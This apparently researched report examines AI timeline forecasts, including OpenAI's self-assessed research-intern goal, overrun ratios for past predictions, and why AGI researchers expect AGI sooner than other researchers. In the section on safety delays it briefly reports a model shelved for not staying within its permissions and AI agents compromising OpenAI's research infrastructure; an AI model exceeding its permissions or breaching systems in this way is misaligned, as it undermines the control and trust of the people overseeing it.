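OpenAI's evidence includes its researchers' rapidly growing use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. For every day a person in the research organisation worked, agents did 3.1 days of work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.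 An agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing useful counts as a full workday.

The success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them. Excluding tasks whose outcome was uncertain, success rates generally rose between January and July. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. The definition of an intern includes longer tasks, of a few days.

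A system that needs help could still count as an intern, since human interns need help too. But OpenAI's definition does not say how much help the system may have or how often it must succeed, so one reader could conclude from the same figures that OpenAI met its goal in the spring, and another that it has not met it yet.

### What a self-assessed success is worth

OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the result and announced that it had succeeded. The students studied by Buehler and colleagues could not do this with their theses, because the university recorded when they submitted. The METR trial is a reason for caution about self-assessment, since the developers who took part were wrong even about whether AI had helped them.

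OpenAI published figures that weaken its own case, including the number of times people had to step in, and warned that its measurements were preliminary. It also pointed out that its researchers had much more computing power than before, which could explain why they were running more experiments. A company that wanted only to look successful could have left all of this out, so the figures are still fairly good evidence that agents had become useful to OpenAI's researchers by September 2026.

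They are much weaker evidence that OpenAI is good at predicting dates. To test that, someone would need to fix the definition before the date arrived. For example, OpenAI could have published 100 research tasks in October 2025, said that an intern should complete 70 of them with no more than one intervention each, and let an outside organisation run the test.

The same difficulty will arise in March 2028. OpenAI describes the automated researcher as a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). It has not said how large an advance would count. If the company published its standard now, other people could check the result. If it also published its estimated probability of success, they could tell whether the date is a belief or only a target. A 30% chance would be reasonable for a difficult target, but it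 would mean that OpenAI expects to miss the date.

For ordinary software, a forecaster could correct the date by adding the average schedule overrun of 20% to 25%. OpenAI announced its March 2028 date 29 months ahead, so adding 25% would move it to about October 2028. But those averages come from projects that developers knew how to build, and nobody knows whether they apply to a system that depends on new discoveries.

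### Delays for safety

A plan to build an AI system usually lists the technical steps, such as training and testing the model, but may not allow for the finished model being unsafe to release. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), reported that OpenAI had abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. The researchers could have completed every technical step on schedule and still missed the release date.

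Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks it paused some training of the models it intended to release while it improved its security. The details of each problem were hard to foresee, but a planner who looked at earlier models could have allowed some time for such problems.

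A delay to one project may have little effect on the laboratory as a whole. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after finding early signs that they might be dangerously good at hacking. The computing power that researchers used for Astra experiments fell by 59.2% the following week, but they made up for about 85% of the drop by using more on other models. A pause like this could make a forecast for Astra much too early while barely changing when OpenAI, or the field, reaches a milestone.

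These delays also affect how to score a forecast. If GPT-6.1 Astra can already do a task, a forecast that AI will be able to do it by October is correct, but a forecast that the public will be able to use such a system by then is wrong unless another company releases one.

### How large the overruns were

The table gives the waits in months and the overrun ratios for the dates where these can be calculated. Urmson's date appears twice, once for each meaning.

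| Date | Expected wait (months) | Actual wait (months) | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papert: simple shapes in July 1966 | Less than 1 | About 43, for similar shapes | Roughly 50 |
| Urmson: a public driverless service | 54 | 67 | 1.2 |
| Urmson: teenagers need no licence | 54 | More than 138 | More than 2.5 |
| Musk: Tesla robotaxis | 20 | At least 74 | At least 3.7 |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of Anthropic's code | 3 to 6 | More than 14 | More than 2.3 |
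| Amodei: models may reach ASL-3 | Up to 10 | About 2.5 | About 0.25 |
| OpenAI: research intern | 11 | About 10, by its own measure | About 0.9 |

Most of these ratios are larger than the 1.6 for the thesis students Buehler and colleagues studied, but they exaggerate some of the errors. Papert's ratio is enormous mainly because he allowed less than a month. Amodei's forecast about code has a ratio of more than 2.3, but so far it is known to have been only about eight months too early, a smaller error than Urmson's on the more generous reading. An eight-month error would hardly matter in a forecast of AGI by 2042.

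The two dates that were met or beaten also had the weakest tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each decided whether their own systems had reached the standard, whereas anyone could see whether a driverless taxi service had opened. Self-assessment does not guarantee success, however. Judging by Anthropic's own figures, the date in Amodei's forecast about code seems too early.

These cases cannot show how often AI researchers miss their dates. People still talk about the Summer Vision Project because it took so much longer than a summer, and a project that finished on time in 1966 would probably have been forgotten. Musk's dates are famous for the same reason. A fair estimate would require every date that a laboratory set over several years, including routine ones that nobody outside heard about.

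## Why people working on AGI name earlier dates than other AI researchers

People who work on AGI expect it sooner than other AI researchers do. This may be the planning fallacy, with AGI researchers collectively underestimating how long their own programme will take. The gap could also arise without any misjudgment, if people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

Most of the evidence dates from before 2015, when AGI was a small specialty with its own conferences. Other AI researchers mostly worked on specific scientific and engineering problems and treated general AI as a distant goal. The two groups knew much of the same technology, so comparing them is more useful than comparing AI researchers with the public.

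### An 18-year gap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, commissioned a collection of public forecasts of human-level AI. AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey results and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and added some missing forecasts. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the resulting 65 forecasts.

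People phrase forecasts in many ways, so AI Impacts converted each one to the earliest year by which the person seemed to think human-level AI would more likely than not exist. This method can make people look more cautious than they are, because someone who agrees that AI will exist by 2060 counts as saying 2060, even if she expects it in 2020.

A colleague of Katja Grace's then sorted the forecasters into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else, relying mostly on what he knew about them, plus some web searches. Grace calls this method quick and imprecise in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (2015). He did not think he had looked at the forecast dates before sorting, but he probably knew some of them, which could have influenced whom he counted as an AGI researcher. The table covers forecasts made since 2000.

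| Group | Number of forecasts | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

Eleven of the 13 AGI researchers (about 85%) named an earlier year than the median AI researcher. If the two groups thought alike, a split that uneven would come up by chance only a few per cent of the time. The size of the gap is much less certain, because moving one or two people from one group to the other could change either median by several years. The groups of futurists and others are too small to say much about.

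According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the earliest forecasts by people working on AGI and by other AI researchers were about five years apart, but the latest were at least 60 years apart.

AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers made their forecasts earlier than the others. If they did, that could explain part of the gap, because people tended to name dates about equally far ahead whenever they were forecasting. If the typical AGI researcher made a forecast in 2004 and the typical other AI researcher in 2010, six years of the 18-year gap would come from when they made their forecasts rather than how long they expected to wait.

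### Asking both groups the same question

Public forecasts are an uneven sample because people choose whether to make them. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, avoided part of this problem by sending one questionnaire to several groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked for the year by which people saw a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents included 72 of the 111 participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford and 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers.

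Alexander Kruel had also interviewed researchers of both kinds, and AI Impacts gives the medians from his interviews. The table compares all three sources.

| Source | AGI researchers | Other AI researchers | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public forecasts since 2000 | 2033 | 2051 | 18 |
| Kruel's interviews | 2031 | 2062 | 31 |
| Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire | 2040 | 2050 | 10 |

AGI researchers gave earlier dates in every case, although the MIRI collection includes Kruel's interviews, so those two rows are not independent. Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire may understate the gap. They received replies from 65% of participants at conferences they had organised or hosted, compared with 29% of the most-cited researchers. If those who did not reply mostly thought the subject far-fetched, their answers would have widened the gap.

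The most-cited researchers were also older than the average academic, but age probably doesn't explain their later dates. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.02) between a forecaster's age and the expected wait.

The two groups also disagreed about how AI would come about. Of the AGI participants, 46% listed whole brain emulation (simulating a human brain on a computer) among the approaches that might contribute most, while none of the most-cited researchers did. But Müller and Bostrom found no relation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. Such a relation would be likely if people were working out their dates from a particular plan for building AI.

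### Experts and non-experts

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used 95 dated forecasts from an earlier version of the MIRI collection to compare experts with journalists, writers and amateurs. Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). They saw no difference between the groups and concluded that expertise added nothing to these forecasts.

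This seems to conflict with the 18-year gap, but Armstrong and Sotala grouped forecasters differently. They counted anyone from a relevant field as an expert, including software developers, so AGI researchers were in the same group as their more cautious colleagues, and their dates would partly offset each other. The non-experts probably included both enthusiastic futurists and sceptics, whose dates would also partly offset each other.

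They also looked at 15 forecasts that had already failed and found that these named similar waits to newer ones. They suspected that the newer forecasts had the same faults. This is weak evidence, because forecasts that name the same wait need not be equally accurate. A 20-year forecast from 1965 has failed, but nobody can score one from 2010 until 2030.

Their argument about feedback is stronger. Unlike weather forecasters, most people who forecast human-level AI never find out how accurate they were. AGI researchers may therefore know more about AI than anyone else and still be no better at predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

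### What people say in public

AI Impacts compared the public forecasts with seven surveys of roughly similar people. In three of the surveys, the median date was 7 to 23 years later than in the public forecasts, and in the other four it was about the same. AI Impacts puts the typical difference at roughly a decade, but calls the comparison rough and did not control for most other differences between the groups.

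AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why public forecasts might lean early. People are more likely to announce a belief they think is unusual. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. Answering a survey takes less effort and is usually anonymous, so people without a strong message are more likely to take part.

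People who collect forecasts can add to the bias by recording only one side of a disagreement. The futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning it could pass for a person in conversation. The original MIRI collection included Kurzweil's forecast but left out Kapor's. AI Impacts tried to remove such errors.

The tendency to publish early dates could explain the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers only if it affected AGI researchers more, and there is little sign that it did. In Kruel's interviews, the AGI researchers' median date was two years earlier than in their public forecasts, while the other AI researchers' median date was 11 years later.

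### Four explanations

Grace suggests that AGI researchers may be "overoptimistic about their own project", as most people are. If so, she would expect the planning fallacy to shorten all their timelines by about the same fraction. A researcher who would otherwise have said 10 years might say 5, and one who would have said 80 might say 40. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers would then be small among the earliest forecasts and large among the latest.

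Self-selection can make AGI researchers' forecasts earlier than other AI researchers' even if no individual makes a mistake. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* starts from the idea that a person's forecast depends partly on what she knows about AI and partly on other things, such as her general optimism or her view of the history of technology. People whose general outlook makes them expect AI soon are more likely to enter the field, and the most optimistic of them are more likely to choose AGI. As a group, AGI researchers will therefore give earlier dates than equally well-informed people chosen at random, and their forecasts should resemble the earlier ones given by other AI researchers.

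A stake in the result could also lead forecasters to name earlier dates. One theory is that they favour dates 15 to 25 years ahead, which are near enough to make their work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. Forecasts would then cluster in that range. Armstrong and Sotala did find a cluster there, but it was just as large among non-experts, most of whom had no career in AI to protect. They also rejected the theory that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying, because only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

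The remaining possibility is that AGI researchers are better informed, perhaps because they see progress before other researchers hear of it. Grace thought that their dates might then fall within a narrower range, or that they might all avoid certain dates that less informed people still name. However, knowing the remaining obstacles could also lead them to name later dates.

How these forecasts should be used depends on which explanation is right. If AGI researchers know better, their dates deserve more weight than other people's. If they are too optimistic about their own work, their estimates should be lengthened. If optimists were more likely to choose the field, the forecasts should also include people who didn't enter it.

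### How much selection alone can do

Suppose that AI researchers' expected waits for AGI follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 40 years, so the logarithms of the waits form a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithms is 1, about two-thirds of researchers expect a wait of between 15 and 109 years.

Now suppose that only the 30% of researchers with the shortest expected waits go into AGI work. Their median is the 15th percentile of the whole field, which lies 1.04 standard deviations below the middle of the bell curve. Their median wait is therefore 40 × e^(−1.04), or about 14 years, which is 26 years shorter than the field's, although nobody has changed their mind. The researchers who stay out have a median of 59 years, so they look more cautious than the field as a whole.

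If expected dates instead have no effect on who takes up AGI work, but everyone who does so divides their expected wait by 1.64, the thesis students' overrun ratio, the median wait falls from 40 years to about 24. The table shows the range of waits under these and two other assumptions.

| Group | Earliest tenth expect AGI within (years) | Half expect it within | Nine-tenths expect it within |
|---|---|---|---|
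| All AI researchers | 11 | 40 | 144 |
| AGI researchers, if only the earliest 30% enter | 6 | 14 | 22 |
| AGI researchers, if all shorten their waits by 1.64 | 7 | 24 | 88 |
| AGI researchers, if early dates gradually raise the chance of entering | 7 | 24 | 87 |
| AGI researchers, if knowledge clusters their dates around 24 years | 13 | 24 | 46 |

With a strict 30% cut-off, nobody working on AGI would expect to wait more than 24 years for it. People don't choose careers that way, so the gradual version is more realistic. In that version, the chance of entering the field is inversely proportional to the square root of the expected wait, so someone who expects AGI in 10 years is twice as likely to enter as someone who expects it in 40.

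Gradual selection, in which researchers are more likely to work on AGI the sooner they expect it, produces almost exactly the same forecast waits as the planning fallacy. If the waits are log-normally distributed, this selection shortens the whole distribution by a constant fraction and leaves its shape unchanged. Even a perfect survey of thousands of researchers could not separate the two explanations by comparing the shapes of the distributions.

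A small sample might not distinguish stronger selection from the planning fallacy. With the strict cut-off, every AGI researcher would name a date earlier than the field's median, compared with 69% if the planning fallacy shortened all their estimated waits. In the MIRI collection, 85% did. If the true proportion were 69%, a sample of 13 people would still include 11 or more early ones about 18% of the time.

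The explanation that knowledge makes AGI researchers' dates cluster fits less well. In the example, the earliest AGI researchers would give slightly later dates than the earliest people in the field as a whole, but in the MIRI collection the AGI researchers gave earlier dates throughout. Knowledge could also make all AGI researchers' dates earlier without narrowing the range, which would look like the planning fallacy. Grace likewise concluded that all her explanations would produce similar graphs and roughly fitted the data.

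Correcting for the wrong explanation could leave a large error. Multiplying AGI researchers' forecast waits by 1.64 would exactly undo the planning fallacy in the example. With the strict cut-off, the same correction would turn 14 years into 23, still far short of the field's median of 40.

### How large the selection effect might be

AI Impacts argued that self-selection probably makes AGI researchers' dates at most two decades too early, because their dates are about two decades earlier than other AI researchers' and other explanations could account for some of that gap. But if knowledge of the obstacles makes AGI researchers' dates later, self-selection could be making them earlier by more than the gap.

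AI researchers in general may also be more optimistic than people who chose other careers. AI Impacts thought this could add several more decades of bias, based on the gap between AI researchers and the six "others", whose median was 2101. Six people are a poor guide to what a well-informed outsider would think, but the warning is still influential. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites it when noting that surveys may include too many optimists.

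The wider field's forecasts have since moved closer to those of AGI researchers. Its 50% date for HLMI became more than a decade earlier between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys alone. We would expect this shift if Grace's knowledge explanation were right, because other researchers would eventually learn what AGI researchers already knew. The shift does not confirm the explanation, since both groups' dates could still be too early, and HLMI has a more demanding definition than many of the older forecasts used.

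### Tests that could separate the explanations

Researchers could follow people before and after they start working on AGI. They could also ask AGI researchers to forecast a rival's project as well as their own. The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Date after starting AGI work | Forecast for a rival's project |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | Moves earlier | Slower than one's own |
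| Self-selection | Was already early and does not move | Equally early |
| Stake in the result | Moves earlier, at least in public | Depends on whether a rival's success helps or hurts |
| Better knowledge | Moves in either direction | No general difference |

Forecasts from people who leave AGI work would also be informative, because they keep most of what they learned but no longer have a plan to carry out. They also lose at least some of their stake in the work, although former employees may still own company shares. If they name later dates after leaving, better knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason their original dates were early.

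For the rival test, suppose two laboratories are equally advanced. Staff at laboratory A expect to reach a milestone in 2030 and expect laboratory B to reach it in 2033, while staff at B expect the reverse. At least one group must be wrong, and the pattern resembles Buehler and colleagues' finding that students were more optimistic about their own assignments than observers were. However, each group also knows its own unpublished results and not its rival's. For a fair test, researchers would have to use projects that both sides understand, or wait to see which forecasts were right.

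### Asking the same researchers again

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, followed researchers over time, although not to test self-selection. In 2019 they contacted all 352 people who had answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey and could match the 2016 and 2019 answers of 49. The group's 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, so the expected wait grew from 46 years to 57. With so few people, a change of this size could easily be due to chance.

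All 49 researchers were already publishing AI research in 2016, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare those who later moved into AGI work with those who did not. Their results therefore can't show whether moving into AGI work changes people's dates. A study of that question would need a comparison group, because dates can shift for everyone at once. After the release of ChatGPT, for instance, a researcher who joined an AGI laboratory might have made her date ten years earlier, but so might a colleague who stayed at a university.

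Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new group of researchers in 2019. Academics expected to wait about 9% longer for HLMI than other respondents, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% shorter to 53% longer, so the data are consistent with either no difference or a large one. The analysis did not separate companies trying to build AGI from other employers. When Zhang and colleagues considered all their variables together, only the wording of the question clearly affected the dates.

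Zhang and colleagues also found that researchers who expected narrower milestones soon, such as an AI system writing a bestselling novel, were not more likely to expect HLMI soon. This bears on the planning fallacy because the two forecasts should go together if people dated HLMI by adding up the steps towards it. But each person forecast only three milestones, so Zhang and colleagues could have missed a weak relationship.

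### Laboratory staff and academics since 2025

AGI is no longer a small specialty, and the closest modern comparison is between staff at the leading AI companies and academics. In 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, including seven who worked at these companies, four who had left them and nine academics. Most of the seven current employees saw a fairly clear path to AI that can automate AI research, through steady improvement of existing methods. The academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. The former employees had mixed views.

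The interviewees suggested three reasons for the difference. Some company staff attributed it to self-selection, saying that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the leading laboratories. Sceptics pointed out that companies depend on investors and gain by exaggerating. A former employee thought the main reason was that people inside the laboratories had watched arguments against rapid progress fail every few years.

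Academics may have their own reasons to sound cautious. One doctoral student said that anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture. Some of the gap could therefore come from academics who give later dates than they expect, or who avoid the subject.

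Field and colleagues did not choose a random sample. They invited 182 people and found some of the participants through other people's recommendations. They asked how AI research might become automated, but did not collect dates that could be compared with the MIRI forecasts. Their interviews can show which explanations researchers find plausible, but not how much each one contributes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is larger, and its results look different. In *Introducing LEAP* (November 2025), the institute reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. This is evidence that technical knowledge is not a major cause of early dates. It is weaker evidence about the effect of working on AGI, because the industry group includes many people who do not work at the leading AI companies.

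The panel's median expert expected much less progress than the heads of those companies. The heads' stake in their companies and their early view of new systems could each explain the difference. So could self-selection, since someone who expects AGI soon is more likely to found a company to build it. Part of the difference may also come from comparing public statements with survey answers, since the older data suggest that surveys give dates about ten years later than public statements do.

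The Forecasting Research Institute plans to survey the same people for three years. In June 2026 its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* described the first repeat of a question from the opening round, held in the summer of 2025. If enough panellists move between universities and AGI laboratories during the three years, the institute could check whether their forecast dates changed before or after they moved, and compare them with colleagues who stayed.

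## What researchers say about progress in their own subfield

A researcher who is asked when AGI will arrive has to imagine how the field will get there. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson instead asked people with about twenty years in a subfield of AI how far the subfield had come in that time, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. Most of their answers implied that human-level AI was centuries away, although researchers who named a date directly usually put it a few decades ahead.

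### Hanson's question

Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, went to a conference on probability methods in AI in 2012. The most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 27% of its sentences as true and 8% as describing something important. Hanson guessed that in twenty years his area had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability, and that progress had not sped up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

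If a subfield covers 10% of the distance in 20 years, the whole journey takes 200 years at a constant rate, which leaves 180. In general:

remaining years = years worked × (1 − fraction covered) ÷ fraction covered

Small differences in the fraction matter a great deal. An answer of 20% leaves 80 years, 5% leaves 380, and 1% leaves 1,980.

Hanson called this an outside view because it relies on the subfield's past pace rather than a plan for finishing. It differs from the outside view that Kahneman's curriculum expert took, because there is no finished case of a subfield reaching human level to compare with. It is more like asking Kahneman's team how much of the course it had written in its first year. The team would still have had to guess how much remained, and an optimist could guess too little.

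Until 2017, Hanson kept asking people he met at conferences about progress in their field. He asked them to judge the field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well. The table gives ten of the roughly 15 answers, from AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, with the wait each implies.

| Year | Person and subfield | Covered in 20 years | Implied further wait (years) | Change of pace |
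|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 10% | 180 | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall, computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Not recorded |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie, language processing | 20% | 80 | Not recorded |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese, early human vision | 5% | 380 | Slower |
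| 2015 | Francesca Rossi, constraint reasoning | 10% | 180 | Slower |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz, language processing | 10% | 180 | Faster |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault, robotics | 5% | 380 | Faster |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt, explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 | Not recorded |

Two people said that AI had passed human level in constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that meet a set of conditions) twenty years earlier. General AI did not follow, so reaching human level in one subfield may be weak evidence about progress in AI as a whole.

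All four people who saw progress speeding up answered in 2014 or later, and three of them said it had sped up only in the previous five years or less. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, spread through AI in those years. Hanson's 2012 impression of a steady pace may have been accurate when he wrote it but out of date soon afterwards.

### The same question in a larger survey

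AI Impacts asked some of the researchers in its 2016 survey a similar question. The researchers named the area they had worked in longest, said how long they had worked there, and estimated how much of the distance to human level the area had covered since they started. *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, by AI Impacts, compares the results with Hanson's. Counting from 2020, the median time to human level was 372 years in Hanson's sample and 36 years in the survey.

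Hanson suspected that experience explained the difference, since everyone he asked had spent at least twenty years in their field. AI Impacts divided its 107 usable answers into groups to check this.

| Time in the subfield | People | Median wait from 2020 (years) | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 | 2162 |

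The eight people with the most experience are also among the 38. Even they implied a much shorter wait than Hanson's sample did, and eight people are too few to estimate the wait to within decades.

AI Impacts also left out four people who said their area had already reached or passed human level. Excluding them makes sense for estimating how much work remains, but it makes progress in the typical subfield look slower than it was.

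### Why veterans' answers imply longer waits

If progress has sped up, accurate answers from veterans and newcomers can still lead to different estimates of the time remaining. The calculation divides the remaining distance by the average speed of progress during each researcher's career. A veteran's average includes the earlier, slower years, so it gives a longer estimate.

Suppose a subfield advanced half a point a year until 2011 and 2.5 points a year from 2011 to 2016, with 80 points still to go. Someone who started in 2011 has seen 12.5 points of progress, so her answer implies 32 more years. Someone who started in 1996 has seen 20 points, an average of one a year, so his answer implies 80. The newcomer is right if the recent pace continues, but the veteran may be closer if it was a brief spurt.

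Most researchers surveyed said progress in their area had sped up. In 2016, 67% said it had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 10% said the first half. In the 2023 survey, 60% said the second half.

Acceleration may not be the whole explanation, however. In the example, the veteran reports more progress than the newcomer (20% of the way against 14%), as he should, because he has seen fifteen more years of it. But the waits implied by the real answers suggest that newcomers had reported covering about 15% of the distance and veterans 12% to 15%, assuming that the typical newcomer in 2016 had worked for about five years and the typical veteran for 20 to 25.

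For both groups to be right about the same subfield, almost all of its progress must have happened in the last five years. That is possible where deep learning had replaced older methods. The two groups would also disagree if people had no real way to measure the distance and wrote down a modest number, such as 10% or 15%, whatever their experience. The formula would then produce longer forecasts for people with longer careers.

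Experts in the same subfield can disagree. Cardie said in 2013 that language processing had come 20% of the way in twenty years, while in 2016 Kautz put the figure at 10%. At those rates, the remaining progress would take 100 years longer by Kautz's estimate than by Cardie's.

"A fraction of the way" also depends on the scale. A subfield that has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years needs another 380 years if it adds the same amount each year. If the distance covered doubles every two years, it needs less than nine more years. A researcher who thinks in doublings could therefore answer 5% and still expect human-level performance within a decade.

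AI Impacts suggests that newcomers may also think recent progress is more significant than it is. If inexperience generally made people overexcited, newcomers should also expect HLMI sooner when asked directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports no significant relation between time in the field and the expected date of HLMI in the 2023 survey. The comparison used only about 200 people, so it could have missed a modest difference, but not one as large as the gap between 24 and 142 years.

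### Testing the inside-view explanation

*Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015) lists nine possible reasons why the answers Hanson collected implied much longer waits than direct forecasts did. The table compares each reason with the 2016 survey results.

| Possible reason | Evidence from 2016 |
|---|---|
| Hanson happened to ask people in slow subfields, or people who were hard to impress | Likely, since a larger sample gave a median of 36 years |
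| People tended to agree with Hanson in conversation | Possible, since veterans who answered a written survey implied a shorter wait than his sample |
| Direct forecasts take the inside view and are too early | Little support, since both questions gave the same median year |
| Different people answer the two questions | Likely, since the gap vanished when one group of researchers supplied both sets of answers |
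| Nobody can estimate the fraction | Some support, since newcomers and veterans seem to have given similar fractions |
| Nobody can estimate the date | Some support, since changes of wording moved the date by decades |
| People don't describe steady exponential growth as acceleration | Little support, since two-thirds did report acceleration |
| A few fast subfields will be enough to produce human-level AI | Untested, since AI Impacts extrapolated from the median subfield |
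| Researchers have good reason to expect faster progress | Mixed, since most had seen acceleration but did not give earlier dates than a constant rate implied |

The inside-view explanation matters most here because it is close to the planning fallacy. If it were right, the question about past progress should have produced later dates than the direct question. But in 2016 the median researcher gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, or by 2056, and the answers about past progress also implied 2056.

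The two methods roughly agreed again in 2023, as they had in 2016. The extrapolation, supposedly the outside view, gave a median of 19 years, slightly more optimistic than the 24 years from the direct question.

This result removes what had looked like good evidence that AI researchers give earlier dates when they forget to consider past progress. It does not prove that the dates they give directly are unbiased. Both answers depend on how much work people think is left, so an optimist could give early answers to both. AI Impacts also compares reaching human level in one area with doing every task, which should take longer.

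### All tasks and all occupations

Changing the wording had a much larger effect than asking about the past. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could do every task and others when machines could do every occupation. In all four surveys, the forecast date for occupations was decades later, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap (years) |
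|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The published paper gives the 2022 date for all tasks as 2060, a year later than Portfolio does. AI Impacts assigned the questions to researchers at random, so the gap comes from the questions, not from differences between the researchers who answered them.

The order of the questions may be part of the reason. Researchers in the occupations group first estimated when four jobs would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, estimated a date for it, and finally estimated a date for all occupations. Someone who has just predicted that one job will last a century is unlikely to predict that every job will be automated within forty years. Researchers in the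 tasks group did not have to think of a hard case.

Researchers also give later dates when asked for a probability instead of a year. In 2023, those asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years ahead. Those asked for the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years gave answers that put the 50% point 34 years ahead.

### Dating one's own job

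The group asked about occupations also had to estimate when its own work would be automated. The table gives median answers from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), with "all tasks" included for comparison. The two columns come from different groups of respondents.

| What machines can do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
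| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| All occupations | 90 | 0.01% |
| All tasks | 40 | 10% |

AI researchers expected their own job to last longer than the other three jobs they were asked about. They predicted it would be automated ten years after machines could do every task, including those in AI research. The 2023 respondents also expected their own job to be automated later than surgery and HLMI to arrive before that. When AI Impacts asked them to name one of the last jobs to be automated, they most often chose computer and mathematical occupations (91 answers), a category that includes AI research, ahead of the sciences (77) and healthcare (56).

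People may notice more of the difficulties in the job they know best. An AI researcher knows how often experiments fail for undocumented reasons, but may think of truck driving as keeping a vehicle on the road and forget about loading, paperwork and breakdowns. Researchers may also want their own skills to be hard to replace. Or AI research could in fact be harder to automate than driving.

Comparing AI researchers' forecasts with those of people in the other three jobs would help separate these explanations. If truck drivers and surgeons also gave their own jobs the latest date, familiarity or pride would be the likely cause. If they agreed that AI research would be automated last, the researchers' order would look more like sound judgment.

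Later answers already suggest that the researchers had misjudged their own job relative to others. Between 2016 and 2023, their forecast dates for truck drivers, surgeons and salespeople moved later, but their date for AI researchers moved earlier. Most of that shift seems to have come after 2022. Among researchers who named years, the date for AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys (95% confidence interval 9 to 35 years).

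AI companies have since automated a large part of the work. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the leading companies are close to handing over the execution of AI research, including most of the coding, to AI. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent labour for every human workday.

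Nobody has yet automated the whole job of an AI researcher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best systems can finish research tasks that take experts hours or days, but that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. It also cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. The median answer in 2016 implied a 50% chance that AI researchers would be automated by 2066. That forecast now looks decades too late, though it could still prove right if the last part of the job is very hard.

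Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code was too early even for Anthropic, which reached that share only in 2026. A company head who forecasts a few months ahead can easily err in the opposite direction from survey respondents who forecast fifty years ahead.

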